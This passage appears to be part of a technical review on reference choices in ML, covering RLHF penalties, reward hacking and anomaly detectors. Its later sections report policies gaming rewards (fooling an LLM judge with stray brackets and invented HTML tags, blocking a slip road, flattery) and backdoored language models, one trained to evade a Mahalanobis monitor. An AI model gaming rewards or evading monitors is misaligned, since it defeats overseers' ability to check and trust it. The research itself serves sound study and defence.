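With the average state as an explicit baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave similar results. Methods with implicit baselines agreed less consistently. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes a prediction back through the network according to a chosen rule. Its results correlated at 0.95 with multiplying each input by its gradient under two rules, but at only 0.68 under a rule that keeps only positive contributions. That last rule in effect compares each neuron with a case in which the inputs opposing it are unchanged, so no single input to the network serves as its baseline. Anyone who uses such a method has still chosen a reference, though one that is hard to state.

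An implicit zero can also be a strange comparison. In the system's original units, it is a state that the system never visits.

The equations describe the physical system, not the network, so an explanation that disagrees with them may mean that the network learned the wrong relationships. Sensitivity isolates this possibility because a computer can calculate the network's own rates of change exactly. Explanations often agreed least with the equations where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow in stable regions, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong sensitivities. A developer who trusted an explanation because the forecast was accurate would be most misled in those regions.

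### From small systems to large language models

The conclusion about reference distributions carries over from Tracr models to large models, because resampling preserves whatever the prompts share, regardless of model size. One worked example is enough to show that a patch can succeed without revealing the mechanism the model normally uses.

Success rates and rankings of methods are much less likely to carry over. *Tracr* (2023) concedes that researchers will probably never compile a full language model. Gupta and colleagues' models each perform a single task, but the researchers argue that these models still provide a worst-case test, since a method that fails on something so simple will not succeed on a large model. But two gradient-based algorithms did badly in their tests, and the researchers found that the models' gradients were unusually small, possibly because of how they had trained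 the models. A method can therefore fail on an artificial model because of how that model was built.

Liu and Chen's models are closer to real use, since everything except the planted pathways came from ordinary training. But the planted pathways cannot show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The same check had caught 80 to 94 percent of misleading successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through pathways within usual ranges. The low figure is therefore good evidence that misleading successes through visible pathways are rare on these tasks, but almost no evidence about those through pathways within usual ranges.

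Liu and Chen found suspicious cases in one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred the alignment search from using the strongest directions, about 30 percent of its successes on verb agreement depended heavily on neurons operating outside their usual ranges. The model had no planted pathway to switch off, so they could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

Bayat Makou and colleagues faced the same difficulty with ordinary Pythia language models. Under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them, as if they were specialised for it. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. They conclude that it came from the resampled activations. But zero and mean ablation left little signal to measure, so these methods could have missed a small but real specialisation. If the researchers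 had used a compiled model, they could have checked for specialisation by reading the program.

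## Training experiments with different reference policies

A comparison of models trained with different reference policies is only informative if it separates three variables: which model is the reference, how strongly the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it (β), and whether the reference changes during training. A report that says only that training "used a KL penalty" leaves out all three. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, states each of them. Its reference is the model from the previous training stage, β is 0.1, and the reference stays frozen.

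### Direct preference optimisation with different references

Liu, Liu and Cohan varied both β and the reference in DPO. They started from two 7-billion-parameter models already trained to follow instructions, Mistral and Tulu 2, and trained them on 64,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. For the final test, each trained model answered about 800 instructions, and GPT-4 compared those answers with its own. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, adjusted for the length of the answers.

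In the first experiment, each starting model was its own reference and only β changed. The third column shows how often the trained Mistral model gave a higher probability to the better response in a new pair.

| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 |
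| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with a β well below 0.1, the value developers had previously used for them. But the best value was close to values that harmed performance. For Tulu 2, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left the model worse than before training.

The Mistral model's implicit reward ranked pairs only slightly more accurately as β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, was reduced. Its accuracy rose from 72 percent at 0.1 to 77 percent at 0.005. But the model's responses at 0.005 scored lowest of any trained version, so a model can get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty let the probabilities of a small number of tokens change drastically. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and responses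 became longer. Because the penalty applies to whole responses, it doesn't prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

Tuning β also reversed a published ranking. ORPO, a method without a reference policy, had scored 14.7 on this test, while an earlier DPO model based on the same Mistral model had scored 13.4 with a β of 0.1. When Liu and colleagues repeated DPO with the same β, they got 14.0, still below ORPO, but with a β of 0.01 they got 16.3. The original comparison had therefore shown that ORPO beat DPO with a poorly chosen β, which is little evidence about whether training needs a reference policy.

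They tested that question themselves, using the best β for each method. DPO without a reference scored 12.8 and produced responses about twice as long as ordinary DPO's. DPO scored 13.6 when the reference was the probability of the response without its prompt.

They then replaced the reference with a stronger model, either a later instruction-tuned Mistral model, which scores 20.6 on the test, or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scores 34.4. The table gives the best score across all values of β.

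| Reference | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Later Mistral model | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.4 | 11.2 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training (Tulu 2 is based on Llama 2). Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the trained model, perhaps through similar architecture or training data. Four pairings are too few to establish this, and the gain for Tulu 2 was small. Compatibility also can't require a shared tokenizer, since Llama 3 helped Tulu 2 despite having a different one.

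Part of the gain for Mistral may have come from imitating a better model. The best β with the later Mistral reference was 1, a hundred times the best value with the model's own reference. Most of the improvement remained even at a β of 10, where the penalty is too strong for the preference data to have much influence. The model scored 18.7 at that setting, whereas with its own reference and a very large β it would have stayed near 7.6.

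The choice of β also affects how good a reference looks. With β at 0.1, Mistral scored 3 points lower with the Llama 3 reference than with its own, but the gap was less than 1 point when each reference was used with its best β.

### Reference resets

Most developers keep the reference fixed. Others periodically reset it to the current policy, so the penalty limits movement away from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. Resets for reasoning models are meant to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

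*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) compares reference resets with a fixed reference on summarising Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained the policies on the smaller model's rewards alone. They could therefore use the large model to check, throughout training, whether a rising reward meant better summaries. For policy training, they used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

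The table shows how often the large reward model preferred a policy's summaries to the reference summaries in the dataset.

| Model | Before GRPO | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Because *k* rounds with resets have the same theoretical optimum as one round at β/*k*, resets might only be an indirect way of weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in three ways. On Pythia 1B, no constant β with a fixed reference matched resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and reducing β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where resets would have happened. This did better than a constant β but still didn't match resets. Finally, they compared five rounds at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06, which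 should have the same optimum. The two policies scored similarly under the small reward model, but the policy trained with resets scored much higher under the large one.

The formula for the optimum therefore predicted the training reward fairly well but not the quality of the summaries. Different responses can earn the same training reward, and the course of training affects which ones the policy learns. Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead to flatter optima, where small changes to the model barely change the reward. A sharp peak in a reward model is more likely to be an error, because people's judgements seldom change abruptly between similar responses. As the training gradient shrank late in each round of their runs, the small reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Longer rounds worked better, as this explanation predicts, but took more compute, so Ackermann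 and colleagues usually reset the reference every 200 steps.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives another reason for resets. Training can narrow a policy's responses so much that the best ones become too unlikely to be useful. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty strong enough to preserve the variety would also keep the policy from improving substantially. With resets, the policy can take many small steps under a strong penalty. The paper proves that the policy then keeps the original model's coverage of good responses if training solves each round accurately enough. This condition is also consistent with the benefit of longer rounds.

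Resets made little difference to DPO in the same summarisation experiments, changing the win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO gains less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

If flatness is what matters, developers could aim for it directly with gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients and needs no reference policy. The researchers compared it with the other methods on general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results.

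| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In these runs, resets had no clear advantage over a fixed reference. The runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and could stop early, so there was time for only a few resets, which may explain part of the difference.

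The smaller gaps in this table are also uncertain. The researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including training the starting model and the reward model. Across the three repetitions, the win rate with a fixed reference ranged from 25.1 to 38.5 percent. Gradient regularisation did best in two of them, and resets did best in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. Since each repetition changed the reference and the reward model together, we can't tell which caused the variation.

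The theory behind gradient regularisation also assumes continuous actions, but text is made of discrete tokens. The reward can also be wrong in flat regions as well as sharp ones. So far, the evidence that gradient regularisation can replace a reference policy comes from experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### Training without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, dropped the penalty, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it to keep training stable. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no penalty. Practice was still divided in 2026, when *iGRPO*, a method for mathematical reasoning, included the penalty.

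Developers most often remove the penalty on tasks such as mathematics, where a rule can check the final answer. On these tasks, they want the model to move far from its starting point and worry less about errors in the reward. The penalty also slows training and does not always improve the result.

Training runs that keep a penalty can still differ in the reference they use. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* classes the objectives used for the Kimi models among those that measure departure from the most recent policy. Such a penalty limits the size of each step but allows the model to end up far from where it began, so it may be more like having no penalty than like having one with a fixed reference.

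A small experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows why the source of the reward matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured final accuracy against the known answers. In some runs, the reward came from a rule that compared the model's answer with the correct one, and in others it came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5.

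| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Removing the penalty did no harm with the rule, but with the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. The researchers saw models fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Both sets of runs used the same problems and starting models, so a developer who dropped the penalty because it was unnecessary with a rule could get a very bad result after switching to a judge.

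The comparison is less reliable as a measure of how much the penalty reduces performance. The researchers took β from their earlier experiments instead of tuning it for mathematics, and a weaker penalty might have closed the gap for the smaller model under the rule. They ran the larger model only once in each condition.

Rules can also reward the wrong thing. In training without a penalty on MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy in the categories where the model initially scored lowest rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000, while accuracy in the easiest categories kept rising slightly. Gradient regularisation avoided the decline, but the experiment did not test whether a KL penalty would too.

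A penalty can also have a purpose unrelated to errors in the reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no earlier model to stay close to. Its GRPO runs penalised departure from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. When the researchers removed this penalty on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, errors increased during training. The penalty had kept the policy from drifting too far from the batch while reusing it for several updates.

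### Replacing the reference with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses, is in theory equivalent to a uniform reference. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether this bonus could replace the usual penalty when a model learns from its own new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They divided the bonus by the length of the response, because a model could otherwise increase it by writing more.

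With a bonus in place of the KL penalty, all three models overoptimised at the learning rate that had worked well with the penalty: optimising for the reward model's score made their summaries worse. The smallest and largest models trained stably at a learning rate ten times lower, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus, so the bonus was not what kept it stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with every bonus tested, even at a learning rate twenty times lower, and ended up no better than before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, it trained well at the original rate.

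The KL term and the entropy bonus respond differently when a policy starts to produce nonsense. Suppose the reference gives a sensible summary a probability of 10 percent and a nonsensical one a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy now gives each 10 percent. The KL term is zero for the sensible summary and log(0.1/0.000001), or about 11.5, for the nonsensical one, before multiplying by β. The entropy bonus is the same for both summaries if they are equally long, because a uniform reference gives them equal probability.

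Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training rewarded concentrated probability. This prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the original bonus contributed to the failure. Neither this change nor limiting the size of each update prevented the failure in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance. The contrast with the KL penalty is more convincing, because the middle-sized model failed in every configuration with the bonus.

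These failures are consistent with the success of SimPO, a reference-free relative of DPO. SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the model can't keep finding new ones that the reward model overrates, as it can when it generates its own training responses. SimPO also has a fixed margin, which training on self-generated responses lacks, and this margin may do much of what a reference does in DPO. When Çağatan and Akgün trained a small model with DPO, the reference's average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could have approximated it.

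### Pessimistic reward models

Another way to do without the penalty is to make the reward model harder to exploit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train a reward model in the usual way and then continue its training against an adversary. In each round:

1. A base policy writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the current reward model picks its favourite.
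2. Training lowers the reward of that favourite relative to the reward of a response from a reference policy.
3. Training also keeps the reward model accurate on the human preference data, so it can't simply give every unfamiliar response a low score.

The aim is to lower a response's score if it is undeservedly high, while the preference data keeps deserved scores high. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared their summaries with ones written by people.

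| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model produced terrible summaries, while the pessimistic one produced the best in the table. The policy trained with the pessimistic model had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference, about twelve times that of the policy trained with the ordinary model and a penalty. Moving far from the reference is therefore dangerous when the reward model is wrong about the responses the policy moves towards, but it is not harmful in itself.

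On this measure, the best result with a pessimistic reward was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary reward with a penalty. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the judge preferred the pessimistic method's summaries between 50.1 and 72.0 percent of the time. The method still has a reference policy, but Xu and colleagues have moved it from the training of the policy to the training of the reward. The method compares the favoured responses with those of a model trained to imitate the dataset, and it draws the 64 candidates from the same model. Errors in responses that this model almost never writes could survive, because the adversary would seldom find them.

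### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

These experiments all test whether a method prevents reward hacking, but deciding whether hacking has occurred also requires a reference against which to compare the trained policy's true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

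Their definition uses the base policy twice. The reward used in training, called the proxy, must have a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*),

where *J* is the average reward over time, with later rewards counting for less, and *R* is the true reward. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible. Someone who trains a model on the negative of the true reward will get bad behaviour, but few people would call it reward hacking.

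In one simulation, self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A policy trained only on speed learned to stop a car on the slip road. This raised the average speed by letting the motorway traffic go faster, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never finished their journeys.

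Laidlaw and colleagues also used their definition to design a penalty. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

Here χ² is a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is in each situation and takes each action. χ² penalises behaviour that is very rare under the base policy more heavily than KL divergence does. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

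A penalty on actions alone gives no such guarantee in general. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. This problem does not arise for a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, because its responses do not affect which prompts come next.

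The table shows the median true reward from five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
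| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty counted as reward hacking in every task. The χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in every task, although only slightly for the chatbot. Its chatbot results also varied less across the five runs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the trained chatbot beat the base policy in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons, compared with 12 to 54 percent with the KL penalty. These results are somewhat optimistic for all the penalties, because the researchers chose the best strength using the true reward, which developers usually can't measure.

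Each task had only one base policy, but the tomato task shows how easily a different one could change whether a robot counts as reward hacking. In this task, a robot earns true reward for watering plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. Laidlaw and colleagues made the base policy by training a robot on the true reward and then making it act at random 10 percent of the time, to leave room for improvement. The robot trained with a KL penalty scored 6.33, higher than the base policy's 5.86, so it did not count as reward hacking. Without the random actions, the base policy would probably have scored about 8.5, as their other robot trained on the true reward did, and the robot that scored 6.33 would have counted as reward hacking.

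Another base policy can also change whether the training reward qualifies as a proxy. Suppose traffic has three states, with speed and true reward as follows:

| State | Speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Congested | 1 | 1 |
| Flowing | 2 | 2 |
| Slip road blocked | 3 | −10 |

If traffic under the base policy is congested half the time and flowing half the time, speed and true reward have a correlation of 1. A policy that always blocks the slip road earns −10, compared with the base policy's 1.5, so it is reward hacking. If traffic under the base policy is instead flowing half the time and blocked half the time, the correlation is −1. Always blocking the road is still worse than the base policy, which now averages −4, but speed no longer qualifies as a proxy, so the definition of reward hacking doesn't apply.

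The second verdict is defensible, because designers who had watched that traffic should never have chosen speed as the reward. But the definition can excuse bad behaviour that the base policy already shows. If a chatbot flatters its users before reinforcement learning and just as much afterwards, it has not become worse than the base policy. A strong enough penalty can always ensure this by keeping the trained model almost identical to the base policy. Developers who report that a penalty prevented reward hacking therefore also need to show how well the base policy behaves.

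## Anomaly detectors tested with different backgrounds and trusted sets

Researchers usually evaluate an anomaly detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal case. If two anomalies score 5 and 9 and two normal cases score 3 and 7, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the detector almost always ranks normal cases as more unusual than anomalies.

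AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high value can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores for normal cases and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5 percent of normal cases then catches about 75 percent of anomalies. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, 100,000 inputs produce about 75 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones.

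### Dividing by a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a density model on small greyscale pictures of clothing and tested whether it could pick out handwritten digits. It rated the digits as more normal than the clothing, with an AUROC of 0.091. When they divided each density by the density under a second, background model, the AUROC rose to 0.996.

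The background model had the same design and learned from the same clothing pictures, but with random pixels replaced by random values. Replacing 10 to 20 percent of pixels worked well in most experiments. The noise damages the shapes of shirts and shoes but keeps broad statistics, such as how much of the picture is black. Over ten training runs, noise alone gave an average AUROC of 0.973. Adding a penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from memorising details, raised the average to 0.994 and made the runs more consistent.

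The ratio worked because black pixels, which are easy to predict, had dominated the original density. The share of black pixels in a picture correlated at 0.85 with its log-density. Both models predict these pixels about equally well, so their contributions cancel in the ratio. Suppose the clothing model gives a shirt a log-density of −500 for its black pixels and −2,000 for the rest, and gives a digit −300 and −800. The digit looks more normal, with a total of −1,100 against the shirt's −2,500. If the background model gives the shirt −500 and −2,300, and the digit −300 and −800, the log-ratio is 300 for the shirt and 0 for the digit. In Ren and colleagues' data, the log-ratios were likewise close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

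The same method raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers among photographs of subjects such as frogs and ships from 0.095 to 0.931. It helped less with DNA, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The normal DNA data were short sequences from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the anomalies came from classes discovered after 2016.

These comparisons changed only the background, not the normal data, so the choice of background accounts for the gains. But choosing the background took some knowledge of anomalies. Ren and colleagues set the amount of noise using other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they report that simulated anomalies can also be used.

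How a detector uses the background also matters. A classifier trained to tell clean clothing pictures from noisy ones scored only 0.455 on digits. In theory it estimates the same kind of ratio, but it can do well in training just by detecting noise, and the digit pictures have no noise.

### Densities of learned features

A density depends on the coordinates used to record the data, so another option is to change the coordinates. Järve and colleagues estimated the density of activations in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. In detecting house numbers among the same photographs, their two density scores had AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.939, while Ren and colleagues got 0.095 from pixels. The two studies used different density models, so the coordinates may not explain the whole gap. The classifier had also learned from labelled photographs, which gave it information that a density model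 of pixels lacks.

Both scores come from one density model, which smoothly maps activations onto a bell curve. One score is the density of the original activation and the other is the density of the point it maps to, so they describe the same data in different coordinates. The table gives AUROCs first for anomalies that resemble the normal data, then for anomalies that do not.

| Normal data | Original activations | Mapped activations | Best of six other methods |
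|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.59, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.94 |

On ImageNet-200, the change of coordinates alone moved the AUROC by about 7 points. Both scores were poor. But a nearest-neighbour detector using the same activations reached 0.82 and 0.93, so the activations contained the necessary information. Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes.

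### What a trusted set does

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the idea with an example in which a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The developers have a trusted set of cases in which the diamond actually stayed there. For a new case, they ask whether the model predicts the picture for the same reason as in those cases.

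These detectors look for abnormal processing inside the model rather than unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The trusted set therefore has to show which internal processes are normal, and the detector usually gets no labelled anomalies to learn from. A detector that only measures distance from the trusted activations can flag an input because its topic is unfamiliar, even when the model processes it normally.

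### "Quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, planted anomalies by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other topics. Each prompt named a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was in an "Alice" group and to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes still gives the right answer, when it was in a "Bob" group. The detector had to flag the Bob cases after seeing only Alice cases.

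An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, and detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, pointed out that a detector could succeed just by identifying which name was in the prompt. The new version replaced each name with a group of 16. The trusted set used four Alice names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test used the other twelve Alice names, twelve Bob names and the hardest quarter. With Mistral and a Mahalanobis distance detector, the extra names lowered the AUROC or failed to improve it on every task except modular addition.

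Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of features: activations, the estimated effects of ablating each attention head, and the effects of ablations on a probe (a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations). They scored these features mainly by Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average or by local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours. Another detector also used the unlabelled test cases and gave extra weight to directions in which they varied more than the trusted cases did.

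| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Ablation effects, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Access to the test cases helped, but all the anomalies in each task came from a single rule. A collection of test cases would be less useful if every anomaly in a deployed system were different.

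Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but were close to guessing on every other task with Llama. On three of those tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. Leaving them out raises Llama's average with Mahalanobis distance from 0.74 to about 0.86. But Llama had learned the faulty rule on city populations, and none of the detectors that combined its layers scored above 0.58 there. The local outlier factor reached 0.99 on the same task with Mistral. So a trusted set that works for one model can fail for another, even when the questions and the planted rule are the same.

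EleutherAI traced much of this to how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, relative to the overall variation. Llama's averages were closer together. Developers could not measure this distance in advance, because doing so requires examples of the anomaly.

The trusted set could also misrepresent normal behaviour. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy cases and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones, and detectors did little better than chance with Mistral. But the answers reversed just as sharply on the population questions, where detectors did well with Mistral, so a shift in the answers doesn't always ruin detection.

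One EleutherAI comparison changed little besides the reference. It used a network trained to convert the original Llama model's activations to a simple standard distribution. Scoring the fine-tuned model's converted activations against that fixed distribution gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Re-estimating the mean and spread from the trusted set raised it to 0.737, almost the same as with unconverted activations. On addition, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to nearly 1. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning or prompt style had moved normal activations away from the standard distribution. Activations from an earlier version of a model may therefore be a poor reference for the current one.

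### Attributing outputs to trusted data

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They ask whether an output depends on the same weights as the outputs on trusted examples:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping its performance on normal data reasonably good.
2. After each change, record how much less likely the model has become to give its original answer to the new input, and do the same for each trusted example.
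3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's record and each trusted example's record.
4. Combine the correlations, usually by averaging, and flag the input if the result is low.

If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detection affects its output on all ordinary aeroplane pictures together. Different changes affect its output on a picture that it calls an aeroplane because of a hidden trigger.

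The main tests used backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger in the input. The language models responded with a hostile phrase when the input contained a particular tag or, in a harder version, when the user's biography described a software engineer. In another version, training also penalised the model if a Mahalanobis detector could identify its triggered activations.

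| Backdoor in Gemma 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, brief training | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Tag, longer training | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Tag, trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 1.000 |

These scores are excellent, but the last row is biased towards the new method, functional attribution, because the model was trained to evade its competitor and no model was trained to evade functional attribution. On image backdoors, the method averaged 0.93 on a rating that rises with blocked attacks and falls with lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest rating for each detector, which a defender couldn't do without known attacks. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for detectors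 that use activations.

They also tested it on quirky models that judge sums, where Bob adds one to the first digit and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. It separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, there were only two names, and the detector saw all the test cases together. Ordinary detectors had also done well on arithmetic, so the result gives little evidence of how it would perform on the tasks where they failed.

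### Changing the size and purity of the trusted set

Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set for one image network with one backdoor. With only 50 trusted images, the version that compares an input with its best-matching class had an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 improved it little. But the method needs more normal data than this, because it also uses a separate set to guide the changes to the weights. That set had 2,500 images in the main experiments on the same dataset, and 4,096 examples for the language models.

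*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) also found that the size of the reference set mattered little. As it grew from 5 to 20 samples, false alarms stayed near the intended 5 percent and detection rates hardly changed. But the data were simulated, and a few samples could represent the normal cases well because they all came from the same process, while a chatbot's normal behaviour is much more varied.

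Contamination mattered more. The table shows what happened when Lyons Keenan and colleagues spoiled the trusted images.

| Trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 5% contain the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% contain a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strongest noise added to every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Contamination hurt detection when the trusted examples included the anomaly the detector was meant to find, because a triggered input then correlated with some of those examples. Developers are most likely to make this mistake with an anomaly they don't know about.

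Anomalies in the reference data also weaken detectors for tabular data. Across 47 datasets, *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) found that this contamination lowered AUROC by 11 points for a nearest-neighbour detector and 17 for the local outlier factor. Among established methods, the nearest-neighbour detector was best with clean data and isolation forest was best with contaminated data, so a developer who doesn't know how clean the reference is can't tell which to use. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), 5 percent contamination lowered the AUROC on seven small datasets from 0.833 to 0.751, and 20 percent lowered it only a little further, to 0.720.

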